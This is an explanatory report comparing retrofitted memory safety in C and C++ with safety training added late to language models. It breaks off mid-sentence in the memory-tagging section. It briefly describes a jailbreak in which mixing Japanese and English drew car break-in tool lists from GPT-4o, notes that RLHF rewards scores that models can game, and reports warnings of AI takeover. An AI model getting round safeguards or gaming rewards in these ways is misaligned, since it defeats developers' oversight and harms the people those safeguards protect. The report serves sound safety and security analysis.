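# Whether safety can be added late to machine learning systems: the evidence from memory safety in C and C++

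## The question and the two kinds of system

Retrofitting safety means adding it to a system after the design choices that would most naturally have provided it. Engineers have been doing this for about four decades to programs in C and C++, languages that rely on the programmer to keep a program within the memory it is allowed to use. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now do something that looks similar. They train a model to predict text, then train it to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and accept correction. The question is which of these properties can be added that late and which must be built in earlier.

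The question matters because developers still normally add safety afterwards. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most production systems rely on methods that developers apply after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. C and C++ are a useful comparison because attempts to add safety to them are old enough that we know what they required and how they turned out, including many failures.

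### Memory errors in C and C++

A C program stores its variables at numbered addresses in memory, and the programmer can work with those addresses directly. A variable that holds an address is called a pointer. An array is a row of equal-sized slots, numbered from zero, and ordinary compiled C does not check that a requested slot is inside the row.

```c
int is_admin = 0;               /* 0 means an ordinary user */
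int scores[4] = {0, 0, 0, 0};   /* valid slots: 0, 1, 2, 3 */

scores[3] = 90;                 /* the last slot: fine */
scores[4] = 1;                  /* one slot past the end */
```

The last line writes to a fifth slot in an array that has four. The machine stores the 1 anyway, in the memory just after the array. If the compiler has put `is_admin` there, an ordinary user becomes an administrator, although the program contains no instruction to do this. The fragment combines two published examples. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows a write past an array's end that changes a neighbouring variable. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attacker who flips an administrator flag this way.

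The C standard classes such a write as undefined behaviour, which means it sets no rule for what happens next. The program may crash, carry on normally, or do what an attacker wants. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains in a primer that the result depends on the compiler and the hardware.

Access outside an object's bounds, as in the example, is a spatial error. A temporal error is access to an object after the program has freed it, or handed its memory back for reuse. Suppose a program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it, and the memory manager gives the same memory to a new object, perhaps one that holds text from a stranger's message. When the program follows the old pointer, it reads the stranger's text as if it were the old object. If the old object contained the address of a function to run, the stranger now chooses that address. Szekeres and colleagues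 add that one error tends to lead to others, because the attacker can use it to corrupt more pointers.

Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) report in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that memory-safety flaws make up around two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in every major body of systems software, including Windows, Linux, Android and iOS, and that this share has held for more than two decades. Williams-King and colleagues give a figure of about 70% of all vulnerabilities reported each year. The claim about systems software is safer, because systems software is largely written in C and C++ and plenty of other software is not. Watson and colleagues also point out that one bad line among millions can give an attacker total control of a machine.

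Checking every memory access slows a program down, and speed is one of the reasons engineers still choose C, which dates from 1972, and C++, which dates from 1985. CSET also lists small programs, mature libraries, and compilers for nearly every processor. Billions of lines of code now exist, so a fix that would have taken one line in the language's definition in 1972 is now a problem for everyone who owns some of that code.

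### How developers make a transformer model

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Developers make one in roughly the following order, and safety work can enter at each point.

1. Architecture. Developers fix the structure of the network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), lets each position draw on information from other positions through an operation called attention, and ends in a probability for every possible next token. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the model is processing all arrive in that one sequence. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to a computer that keeps code and data in the same memory. A safer architecture might keep instructions and data apart.

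2. Data. Developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They can filter out harmful material here, or rewrite it.

3. Pretraining. The network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. Training adjusts them to make the quantity $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ small, which amounts to giving a high probability to each token $x_t$ that really came next in the text. Nothing in that sum distinguishes a recipe for bread from a recipe for poison. Safety pretraining therefore works through the text itself. Sam and colleagues use harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, dialogues in which a harmful request meets a refusal, and a special marker scattered through harmful text so that the model learns to predict the marker.

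4. Post-training. Smaller training stages turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Most safety training happens here.

5. Deployment. The finished model goes to users. Developers can still put filters around it, monitor its use, or change how they pick words from its probabilities. Sam and colleagues do the last of these: their search discards any candidate continuation after which the harmful-text marker becomes likely.

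In practice, developers rarely add safety at only one stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm. The 2026 edition, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, finds that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. Developers who add safety in post-training therefore do so while the model is still acquiring some of its most useful skills.

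### Two meanings of "late"

A safety measure can be added late in the making of one model, or late in the technology's history, after an industry has built its tools, hardware and habits around a design that lacks it. People arguing about retrofitting often switch between these meanings, which lead to different conclusions.

Safety can be added late in the making of a particular system or late in the history of the technology. Refusal training comes late in the making of a model, after pretraining, but developers adopted it when chatbots were new. Redesigning the transformer to separate instructions from data would happen before the new model's first training step, but years after the industry had settled on transformers. The same distinction applies to C and C++. Someone who recompiles a twenty-year-old program with bounds checks is adding safety late in both senses. Someone who writes a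 new component in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors, has safety from the component's first line, but half a century after C appeared, and the surrounding code is still old C.

The two kinds of lateness differ mainly in how hard they are to correct. If a property is late only within one model's training, the developer can add it earlier in the next model, which requires a new pretraining run. Sam and colleagues tested this by training small models, of 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens each and starting the safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the text. No comparable experiment exists for a property that is late in the life of a technology. A company that starts over may still depend on libraries and chips built for the old design and engineers trained on it.

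### Designing safety in, or aligning what exists

Williams-King and colleagues argue that safety fine-tuning repeats a mistake from the history of the Internet. Networks on the Internet use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP does not authenticate these announcements, so a network can advertise a short route to addresses it does not own and receive traffic meant for their owners. Redesigning the system would now be very expensive, so engineers are left to build a secure layer on top.

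On this view, safety fine-tuning has the same defect, because a pretrained model can act on far more kinds of input than any set of safety examples covers. Williams-King and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for tools to break into a car. It refused in both English and Japanese, but produced a list when the Japanese request asked for a reply in English. They suspect that the safety examples covered each language but not a mixture of the two. That is a guess about one model from 2024, but it illustrates the kind of gap they mean. They propose building models "architected for security from the beginning", ideally with mathematical guarantees.

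The argument uses "late" in two senses. BGP is insecure because security came late in the life of the Internet, whereas fine-tuning comes late in the making of a single model. Williams-King and colleagues also rest part of their case on the claim that decades of work on securing C and C++ had little success. Watson and colleagues agree that the piecemeal defences contributed to an arms race, but they now think some techniques are strong enough to end it. One of these is hardware that checks memory accesses in C and C++ programs, which is a retrofit. Williams-King and colleagues also accept that adding a secure layer on top can sometimes work.

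*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier version of the view that safety should be designed in from the start. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. If developers attend to safety only later, unsafe choices are already embedded. The paper also uses the Internet as an example. Its designers built an academic tool without considering security, and after decades of patches its protections are still incomplete and increasingly complicated. The paper adds that it takes time to establish that safety methods work, citing Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which was accepted for years before someone found the flaw.

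Hendrycks and colleagues want safety research to start early in the life of the technology. They do not say that safety must precede post-training in any given model. They also give a reason to distrust the whole comparison with software. Gradient descent, not a programmer, sets a network's weights, and nobody can repair the result with a short patch, so one should expect software safety methods not to carry over. Whether a trained network resembles a C program closely enough to support any lesson needs a separate test.

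*Security Mindset*, an essay by a practitioner with more than twenty years in computer security, states the view most bluntly. It argues that a system will fail in any way it was not designed to withstand. Its example of success is a design change that took direct memory management away from developers, after which buffer overflows vanished from web applications.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed that researchers concentrate on "prosaic" AI alignment, which means aligning systems that reach human-level ability by scaling up the machine learning methods then in use, with no new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of such systems at more than 10%. He argued that if such systems are possible, researchers already know roughly what they will have to align, and waiting until the systems are built would teach them little that helps. On this argument, researchers should look for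 alignment methods that fit ordinary machine learning and not delay safety work until there is a better-understood kind of AI.

Christiano did not think this would be easy. No method was ready to implement at the time, and some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the task was probably infeasible without a much deeper theory of intelligence. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be useful, because it would mean developers could not catch up on alignment at the last minute and would have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

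Christiano went on to help introduce RLHF at OpenAI, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He puts the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

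Part of the reason is RLHF, the method he helped to create. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the host of the lectures, regard it as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for high scores and does not ensure that the model pursues the goals its developers intended. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview Christiano gave the following week. In it, he said that better grading and fixing known ways to game it should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

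So Christiano, the person most associated with aligning the systems that exist, is not confident that it will work. His 2016 position still differs from that of Williams-King and colleagues in how it responds to that doubt. They would change what developers build, while he would keep looking for methods that work on what developers are building anyway. A three-year horizon strengthens the practical case for his approach, since an industry is unlikely to replace its basic technology in three years, but it also makes the outcome much worse if the methods fail.

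### Four questions for every case

Szekeres and colleagues asked why engineers had not adopted most published defences for C and C++. They found that some slowed programs too much for the protection they gave, some broke existing programs, some still let attacks through, and some needed changes to source code or compilers that users could not readily make. These reasons suggest four questions that also apply to language models: what does a measure guarantee, how much does it reduce performance, what existing work must change, and who adopts it and why?

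Safety guarantees vary widely in strength. A bounds check on every access rules out spatial errors, whereas a mitigation leaves the error in place and makes it harder to exploit. Watson and colleagues observe that mitigations tend to fail over time because they cover only some attacks or depend on a secret that an attacker can guess or steal. For machine learning models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A low rate is good evidence about how the model handles similar requests, but it does not guarantee that a patient attacker won't find others that work.

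In C and C++, the burden of adding safety is mainly overhead, the extra running time or memory as a percentage of what the unprotected program uses. Szekeres and colleagues put the practical limit on extra running time near 10%. The equivalent for models is the safety tax, which includes lost capability, extra computing and engineers' time. This tax can arise in unexpected places. For instance, Sam and colleagues use passages rewritten by a separate model with 8 billion parameters, which has to process the harmful text before the main training can include it.

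Safety measures vary just as widely in how much change they require to existing systems. A protection for C may require only recompiling the program, or it may require editing the source code or using a new chip. Some protections also have binary compatibility, meaning they work with already compiled, unprotected libraries. Adding a filter to a model leaves its weights unchanged, while fine-tuning alters them. Changing the pretraining data requires retraining from the start, and changing the architecture may also require rewriting the software that trains and runs the model.

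Good answers to the other three questions do not guarantee adoption. Watson and colleagues suspect a market failure in memory safety, made worse because buyers have no common vocabulary for requesting it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition will push AI companies to take shortcuts. They cite Boeing, which accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. A company that makes its model safer bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it matters whether adoption came from a rule, customer demand or savings.

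## Bounds checks added to existing C and C++ code

The obvious repair for the `scores[4]` error is to compare every index with the length of the array before using it. C makes this difficult because a pointer holds an address and nothing else. If `p` points to four-byte integers, then for `p[i]` the machine takes the address in `p`, adds 4 × `i`, and reads or writes whatever is there. In the earlier example the compiler could at least see that `scores` had four slots. Often it sees only this:

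```c
void set_score(int *p, int i, int value) {
    p[i] = value;    /* how long is the array? */
}
```

Different parts of a C program can pass the same function a pointer to an array of four integers or four thousand, and the same machine code runs each time. Programmers usually pass the length as another argument, but the language does not record which length belongs to which pointer. Anyone who adds bounds checks to C therefore has to find somewhere to store the bounds.

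### Fat pointers

CCured and Cyclone, two research systems from the early 2000s, replaced the bare address in a pointer with a "fat pointer", a small record that holds the address and the bounds of the object it points to.

1. The new pointer holds the address 1000, the lower limit 1000 and the upper limit 1016, which is the first byte past the array.
2. When the program moves to slot 4, the address becomes 1016. The limits stay as they were.
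3. Before the write, extra code from the compiler tests whether all four bytes fall inside the limits. They would occupy bytes 1016 to 1019, so the program stops.

This works, but the pointer has grown. On a 64-bit machine an ordinary pointer takes 8 bytes and this record takes 24, which moves everything stored after it:

```c
struct user {
    char *name;      /* ordinary: bytes 0-7     fat: bytes 0-23  */
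    int is_admin;    /* ordinary: bytes 8-11    fat: bytes 24-27 */
};
```

A library compiled years ago still reads `is_admin` from byte 8. That byte now holds part of an address, which is almost certainly not zero, so the library treats every user as an administrator. Recompiling the library would fix this, but the program's owner may not have its source code. Szekeres and colleagues give this loss of binary compatibility as one reason such systems did not spread. They also point out that programmers had to annotate their source code, which is impractical in a large codebase.

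### SoftBound and CETS

SoftBound keeps the bounds in a separate table, so the pointer stays at its normal size and `is_admin` stays at byte 8. The compiler adds code that writes a table entry when the program creates a pointer, copies the entry when the program copies the pointer, and checks the address against the entry before each access. A formal proof shows that SoftBound detects every spatial error, provided that every module of the program has the protection.

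That condition is hard to meet. For example, an old, unprotected library may move an array to a larger block of memory and update the program's pointer but not the table. The table still holds the bounds of the old block, so the next legitimate access sets off a false alarm. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) points out that SoftBound also passes bounds between functions as extra arguments. Code from an ordinary compiler is not built to handle them.

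Other researchers recorded bounds for each object instead of each pointer, so that an old library could change pointers without making the recorded bounds wrong. Szekeres and colleagues describe an early version that made programs 11 to 12 times slower, and a later one, Baggy Bounds Checking, that added 60% to their running time. These tools cannot detect an overflow from one field of a struct into the next, because both fields belong to the same object. In the example above, an overflow that started inside a `struct user` could still reach `is_admin`.

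Bounds checks alone do not catch uses of freed memory. CETS, an extension of SoftBound, invalidates every copy of a pointer to a freed object without having to find the copies. It gives each object a unique number, which it stores in the table entry of every pointer to that object, and keeps a single record of whether the object is still allocated. When the program frees the object, CETS updates that record, and every copy of the pointer then fails its next check. CETS never reuses a number, so a new object at the same address does not make the old pointers valid again. Together, SoftBound and CETS enforce full memory safety, again only if they cover the whole program.

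### What full checking costs

In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues compiled figures on how much memory-safety tools slow programs down. SoftBound added 67% to running time on average. SoftBound and CETS together added 116% on average and 300% in the worst case. AddressSanitizer, a more limited checker, added 73%. Szekeres and colleagues call these figures rough estimates because they came from the tools' developers, who used different machines and sometimes different test programs.

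Newer overhead figures are no lower. Davis and colleagues measured an overhead of 117.4% for AddressSanitizer on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of compute-heavy programs, and cite a published figure of 161% for a modern version of SoftBound with CETS. The test programs have changed since 2013, so this does not mean the tools have become slower, but their overhead is still high after thirteen years of improvements in compilers and processors.

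Szekeres and colleagues derived their adoption threshold of roughly 10% slowdown by comparing the protections in use with those that nobody had deployed. The threshold is based on a small number of cases, and meeting it did not guarantee adoption. Most Linux distributions of the time declined to load main programs at random addresses, which makes attacks harder, because doing so slowed programs by about 10% on 32-bit machines. A tool named WIT also averaged about 10% and went unused, which Szekeres and colleagues attributed to trouble with separately compiled libraries.

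Regehr's *Memory Safe C/C++* lists possible reasons why companies don't use such tools. The slowdown may cost more than the vulnerabilities do, or people may only act as if it does because the slowdown is immediate and a security failure comes later, if at all.

If a protection adds a fraction $o$ to the computing that each request needs, a company with 10,000 busy servers needs $10{,}000 \times (1 + o)$ servers to do the same work.

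| Overhead | Servers needed | Extra servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Google's hardened library, described below) | 10,030 | 30 |
| 10% (the adoption threshold) | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 73% (AddressSanitizer in 2013) | 17,300 | 7,300 |
| 116% (SoftBound with CETS) | 21,600 | 11,600 |

The two lower rows probably overstate the overhead on a real server fleet, because they come from test programs that only compute, whereas servers spend some of their time waiting for disks and networks. The 0.3% is already an average over real services, and it covers far fewer checks.

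The performance overhead of Davis and colleagues' own checker, PTSan, depends heavily on the workload. It was 57.2% on SPEC CPU 2017, but not measurable on the Apache web server, and at most 9% on the database SQLite and 44% on the web server NGINX. PTSan writes an object number into 16 spare bits at the top of each pointer and looks up the bounds in a small fixed table. This uses almost no extra memory, but PTSan can fully protect only about 65,000 objects at once, and it can miss an access to freed memory after it reuses a number. PTSan dates from July 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it will be adopted.

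### What became of full checking

AddressSanitizer became a testing tool. It keeps a map of which bytes the program may currently use and leaves forbidden gaps around each object. If a write just past the end of an array lands in a gap, the tool reports it. It misses a write that jumps over the gap into another live object, because the map records only whether an address is valid, not which pointer may use it. Davis and colleagues demonstrated this with a 2025 flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. The flaw lets an attacker choose how far past the buffer to write, and AddressSanitizer did not report the write.

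AddressSanitizer also uses 3.33 times the normal memory on SPEC CPU 2017. Developers can accept that on a few test machines, and the released program runs at full speed after they fix the errors. But testing only finds errors that the tests trigger.

Apple kept its checks in the released program and asked programmers to supply some of the missing information. Coughlin (2025), in *Eliminating Entire Classes of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities in C and C++*, describes the company's extension to C, `-fbounds-safety`. The programmer marks which argument holds the length of which array:

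```c
void fill(int *__counted_by(count) buf, size_t count) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= count; ++i)   /* bug: should be i < count */
        buf[i] = i;                       /* the compiler adds a check */
}
```

On the last pass through the loop, `i` equals `count` and the check stops the program. Pointers that cross from one function to another keep their ordinary size. Inside a function, the compiler turns local pointers into fat pointers with an upper and a lower bound. Old libraries never use those local variables, so the larger pointers don't cause the compatibility problem that CCured and Cyclone had. This design also reduces the number of annotations.

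Programmers still have to write the rest. Coughlin says this takes about one hour per 2,000 lines, so ten million lines would take one engineer roughly two and a half years. Coughlin calls the effort of adoption the biggest limiting factor. By 2025 Apple had converted millions of lines of C. It had deployed a different protection, which automatically sets variables to zero and needed hardly any work from programmers, on hundreds of millions of lines.

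Apple's extension checks bounds but doesn't check whether memory is still allocated. Code owners who want both checks could combine separate tools. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) reports on combinations of Checked C, a Microsoft extension that also relies on annotations, with memory managers that prevent or delay the reuse of freed memory. Rust programs ran faster than the protected C in seven of nine benchmarks, with the C taking 1.5 to 4.5 times as long. Some combinations did not work at all. For example, adding HWASAN, a relative of AddressSanitizer that puts tags in pointers, to Checked C crashed programs immediately. Overheads measured one tool at a time are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of complete protection.

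Fil-C, a compiler that Filip Pizlo began in 2023, provides both kinds of safety and usually needs few or no changes to the source code. *InvisiCaps* describes Fil-C's design as a practical variant of SoftBound. The design also resembles a software version of CHERI, a processor design that checks bounds in hardware. The program uses ordinary 8-byte pointers. When it stores one in an object, Fil-C stores information about the pointer's bounds in a hidden block of the same size as the object. When the program frees an object, Fil-C sets the object's upper bound equal to its lower bound, so every later access fails. A garbage collector runs alongside the program and releases the memory for reuse only after no pointers to it remain.

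Pizlo has made Fil-C much faster. An early version ran 200 times slower than normal C, and a later one about 10 times slower. The present design is about 4 times slower "in the bad cases". An outside test, which Feedbagel's *Fil-C* attributes to Dan Bernstein, compared nearly 9,000 small pieces of cryptographic software. The Fil-C versions typically needed one to four times as many processor cycles, according to the result quoted in a forum comment by thesz. Another participant in that discussion objected that cryptography is close to a best case, because it does little memory management. In *Fil-C*, Alden (2025) noticed no difference when using the Bash command shell compiled with Fil-C, though Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. The later *Fil-C 0.682* (2026) reports lower overhead from an improved way of storing the bounds.

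In the worst of these cases, the company with 10,000 servers would need 40,000. That rules Fil-C out for most large services, but not for a small program that handles dangerous input and is rarely busy. Alden reports that Pizlo compiled a complete set of Linux user programs with it, after modifying some of the more complex ones.

Fil-C has a different form of the old compatibility problem, because its code cannot link with code from an ordinary compiler. The owner must recompile every library the program uses. *I want extern "fil-c"* (Kožar, 2026) describes a project that automates this and has ported more than 100 software packages. Kožar would like Rust programs to be able to call old C libraries compiled with Fil-C, so that only the code a company has not yet rewritten would run slower. Nobody has built this yet.

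### Google's hardened standard library

Google began with a much smaller set of checks. It uses libc++, a version of the C++ standard library, which provides many basic data structures. One of these, `std::vector`, is an array that can grow. A vector already keeps track of its length, but in ordinary C++ `v[i]` does not compare `i` with that length. The hardened version of libc++ makes the comparison and stops the program if the index is out of range. It also checks that a `std::optional`, which can be empty, holds a value before the program reads it.

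In *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, Dionne, Rebert and colleagues explain that they chose the library because programmers build everything else from its types. They also wanted adoption to take as little effort as possible.

Turning the checks on was still risky. A service might have read one slot too far for years without visible harm, and the new check would make it crash. Yasuda (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, puts the number of production services at Google in the region of 100,000, and their owners had to be willing to accept both the crashes and the slowdown. Google therefore went in stages:

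1. Chrome adopted the hardened library in 2022, and late that year Google's engineers first tried it on the company's server code, in development builds only.
2. They turned it on in tests, where it revealed hundreds of unknown bugs.
3. They left it running in pre-production systems while developers fixed what came up and engineers measured the slowdown.
4. They moved a few live services to it, then expanded over several months in 2024 to the rest, including Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps.

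Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the checks added an average performance overhead of 0.30% across services. They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program accessing memory the operating system has not given it, fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted a practice attack on Google's systems by its own security staff.

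Google measured these results itself, and the 30% figure compares before and after, so other changes may have contributed. The 0.3% overhead figure is more reliable because it covers real work on a very large number of machines, but it is an average, and even 0.3% is a substantial amount of computing at Google's scale. A very small number of components remained without the hardening, and engineers kept unchecked accesses in a handful of places where speed was critical, after reviewing each one.

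Overhead stayed low because the hardened library checks only operations on its own containers, whose lengths are already available, and leaves pointers in their ordinary form with no added bookkeeping. SoftBound has to do bookkeeping whenever a program copies, stores or passes a pointer, even if the program never uses that pointer to reach an array.

Compilers also remove many of the checks. Consider a loop that adds up a vector:

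```cpp
for (size_t i = 0; i < v.size(); ++i)
    total += v[i];
```

The loop condition already guarantees that `i` is in range, so the compiler can delete the second comparison. Where the compiler cannot delete a check, it can use records of how the program normally runs to arrange the code so the common path is fast. Google's engineers also found and removed one unnecessary check in the library, which cut the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%.

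Before the rollout, Google's own experts had expected bounds checks to slow programs down much more than they did. "We thought that bounds checking would be too expensive for production deployment", Yasuda wrote in the slides, which link to an essay by Chandler Carruth, a senior engineer at the company. According to *Story-time*, a reader's summary of that essay, Carruth had believed that checks would severely slow programs down and that turning them on by default was unrealistic. He based this belief on earlier reports and simple experiments, from a time when compilers were bad at removing checks.

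So Carruth's evidence had gone out of date. Yasuda attributes this partly to newer languages, which check bounds by default and whose developers improved LLVM, the compiler framework that Google also uses for C++. Their work reduced the slowdown from adding checks to C++, but Google learned by how much only when it tried them. The old belief still holds for full checking, as the figures for AddressSanitizer and SoftBound show, but not for the partial checking that Google deployed. Partial checking has since spread further, and Sutter's *Poll* notes that the C++26 standard includes a hardened library.

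### What the hardened library leaves unchecked

The hardened library does not add checks to `set_score`, the first example in this section, because `p` is a bare pointer, not a container. Yasuda estimates that Google's C++ code declares on the order of 10 million pointers. Google is moving code towards Safe Buffers, a style of C++ in which the compiler rejects arithmetic on bare pointers and programmers use containers with checks. Coughlin reports that Apple's engineers can convert more than 30,000 lines of modern C++ an hour, but that C-style C++ takes about twice as long to convert as C takes to annotate. The conversion is hard to automate because the code that creates an array is often far from the code that uses it, so a tool has to trace pointers through the whole codebase.

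The library also doesn't check whether memory is still allocated. Google found that spatial errors made up 40% of the memory-safety flaws that attackers were known to have exploited over roughly a decade, so even perfect bounds checks would have left many of the attacks possible. Yasuda says that checks for temporal errors while a program runs now add much less overhead than they used to, but still several times as much as bounds checks.

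Google has instead looked for some of these errors during compilation, which does not slow the program when it runs. Programmers annotate a function to state, for example, that its result points into one of its arguments. The compiler then rejects code that keeps the result after the argument has been destroyed. Google's engineers annotated the core libraries, fixed about 1,000 violations and made the warnings compulsory. Yasuda estimates that this analysis would have prevented about 17% of the use-after-free errors that Google detected in production.

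## Protections against exploitation, in software and in chips

Bounds checks and compile-time analysis leave many errors in existing C and C++ code. Engineers therefore also use mitigations, which make those errors harder to exploit and are the nearest counterpart to a filter around a language model. Most of them interfere with a later step of an attack. In outline, a classic attack on a C program had four steps:

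1. An error lets the attacker write past the end of an array.
2. The excess data overwrites an address that the program will later jump to.
3. The attacker, who has to know where things are in memory, makes the new address point to instructions sent in as data.
4. The program jumps to that address and runs the instructions.

### Four protections in software

When a program calls a function, it saves the address to return to afterwards. It keeps this return address in a region of memory called the stack, near the function's own variables. A stack canary is a random number that the compiler places between them:

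```
| scores | is_admin | canary | return address |
```

An overflow that runs from the array up to the return address changes the canary. The program checks the canary just before the function returns, and stops if it has changed. Szekeres and colleagues put the overhead below 1% and found no compatibility problems, which is why canaries spread widely. Attackers turned to errors that let them write at a chosen distance and skip over the canary. They also found ways to read the canary first, or attacked pointers that no canary protects.

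Non-executable memory blocks the last step of an attack, which is running instructions that arrived as data. The processor lets a program write to a page of memory or run instructions from it, but not both. This check barely slows the program because the processor does it in hardware. Browsers are an exception, since they translate JavaScript into machine code as they run and need to write that code somewhere. Attackers responded by using instructions already in the program, which the processor has to allow.

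To reuse a program's existing code, attackers need to know where it is in memory. Address randomisation hides this by loading code and data at different addresses each time the program starts. But a memory error can also leak an address, which reveals the location of whatever surrounds it. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against targets such as Firefox, Internet Explorer and Flash, that defeated both randomisation and non-executable memory. All six leaked an address and then reused existing code.

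With control-flow integrity, the compiler lists the legitimate destinations of each jump through a pointer and adds code that stops the program if the actual destination is not on the list. The original version slowed programs by about 16% on average and 45% at worst, and it was not in use in 2013. Processors have since taken over some of the checking. Intel's can keep a protected second copy of each return address, and Apple's have attached a cryptographic signature to pointers since 2018. Attackers can still choose a wrong destination that is on the list, or change data without redirecting any jumps.

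The `scores[4] = 1` example from the start of the report is an attack of that last kind, and it succeeds even when all four protections work correctly. With the variables in the order shown above, the write changes `is_admin` and never reaches the canary. The attacker supplies no instructions. Randomisation moves the array and its neighbour together, so the distance between them stays the same. The program then follows its normal path for administrators, which control-flow integrity permits.

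### Assumptions that stop holding

In *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) examine why such defences keep failing. They call a defence fragile if it is liable to fail when one of its assumptions about the attacker, the machine or the surrounding software does not hold. To test for fragility, they drew a graph in which each point is an ability an attacker can have and each arrow is an action that leads from one ability to another. A defence removes some arrows. A program then checks whether the attacker can still reach a goal, such as running arbitrary code or leaking secrets.

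They modelled 40 defences this way. Defences that stop a pointer from going wrong, or catch it when the program first uses it, mostly held up within their stated scope, while those that act later were more fragile. For example, some schemes shuffle a program's code very finely, on the assumption that attackers cannot reuse instructions they cannot find. In the graph, an attacker who can read memory recovers the locations and continues the attack. Researchers took more than a decade to establish that randomising code alone could not stop code reuse.

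Moving a defence to different hardware can also break it. Many graphics processors, which now do most machine-learning work, lack non-executable memory and let programs overwrite code. When Jacobs and colleagues removed non-executable memory and write-protected code from the model, every defence against hijacked jumps became fragile, because an attacker could change the instructions directly without redirecting a jump. Defences that enforce memory safety were unaffected.

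Adding safer code to a protected program can also reopen an attack. Suppose a C program protected by control-flow integrity gains a new component written in Rust. The Rust compiler normally adds no such checks, since safe Rust code can't corrupt its own pointers. But an error in the C code can corrupt a pointer that belongs to the Rust component, which then uses it without checking. Jacobs and colleagues found 55 minimal combinations of early defences that blocked every attack in their model when C code ran alone. Only four still did so when the C code shared memory with Rust. None of the four included SoftBound or CETS, because these let a bad pointer exist until the program uses it, and by then the pointer may have passed to the Rust code.

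The graph includes only known attack techniques, and it tests designs without accounting for mistakes engineers make when building them. The Rust result also assumes that nothing isolates the two components from each other. A good result in this test is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. Still, the results show a useful pattern, which is that a defence that acts late in an attack depends on many other things continuing to work.

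### Intel MPX

Checking bounds early avoids much of that fragility, but it is slow in software, as the previous section showed. In 2015 Intel tried to make it faster with Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), introduced in its Skylake processors. MPX added registers to hold a pointer's lower and upper bounds, and instructions to compare an address with them. Like SoftBound, it kept most bounds in a separate table in memory, and protected programs could still call unprotected libraries.

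Tests on Skylake machines compared two compilers, Intel's own and the free compiler GCC, and measured how much longer protected programs took to run:

| Protection | Intel's compiler | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| MPX, writes only | 19% | 30% |
| MPX, reads and writes | 47% | 152% |
| AddressSanitizer, in software | not measured | 55% |

With GCC, full checking in hardware was therefore much slower than AddressSanitizer, though it also caught more. It was slow because the processor needed two lookups to find a pointer's bounds in the table, and because it carried out most bounds checks one after another when it could have overlapped them with other work. Checking only writes was faster, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that an invalid read can also lead to corrupted data, for example when the program loads the wrong pointer and then follows it.

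Besides being slow, MPX gave no protection against the use of freed memory. In multithreaded programs, a pointer and its table entry could stop matching, which caused both false alarms and missed attacks. Some common C habits, such as using a pointer to move from one struct field to the next, also set off the checks. Between 8% and 13% of the test programs did not run correctly and would have needed substantial changes. Intel's compiler was the faster of the two, but its own bugs broke about a tenth of the programs.

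GCC's developers removed support for MPX in version 9, in 2019, and Linux's developers removed it from the kernel in 2020. Intel could put the instructions into its chips, but it relied on others to maintain the compilers, libraries and operating systems that used them. Those people had little reason to continue when a software tool was easier to use and often faster.

### Memory tagging

In 2019 Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phones, published a scheme with lower overhead, the Memory Tagging Extension. It gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. When a program asks for memory, the memory manager chooses a tag for the new block and puts the same tag into unused bits at the top of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags at each access and reports an error if they differ. When the program frees the block, the memory manager changes the block's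 tag, so old pointers to it no longer match.

The pointer still takes 8 bytes, so structs keep their layout. The tags take 4 bits for every 128 bits of data, or about 3% of memory. These are large practical advantages over fat pointers, but four bits allow only 16 different tags. If an attacker's pointer has one tag and the target block has another chosen at random, the chance that they match anyway is

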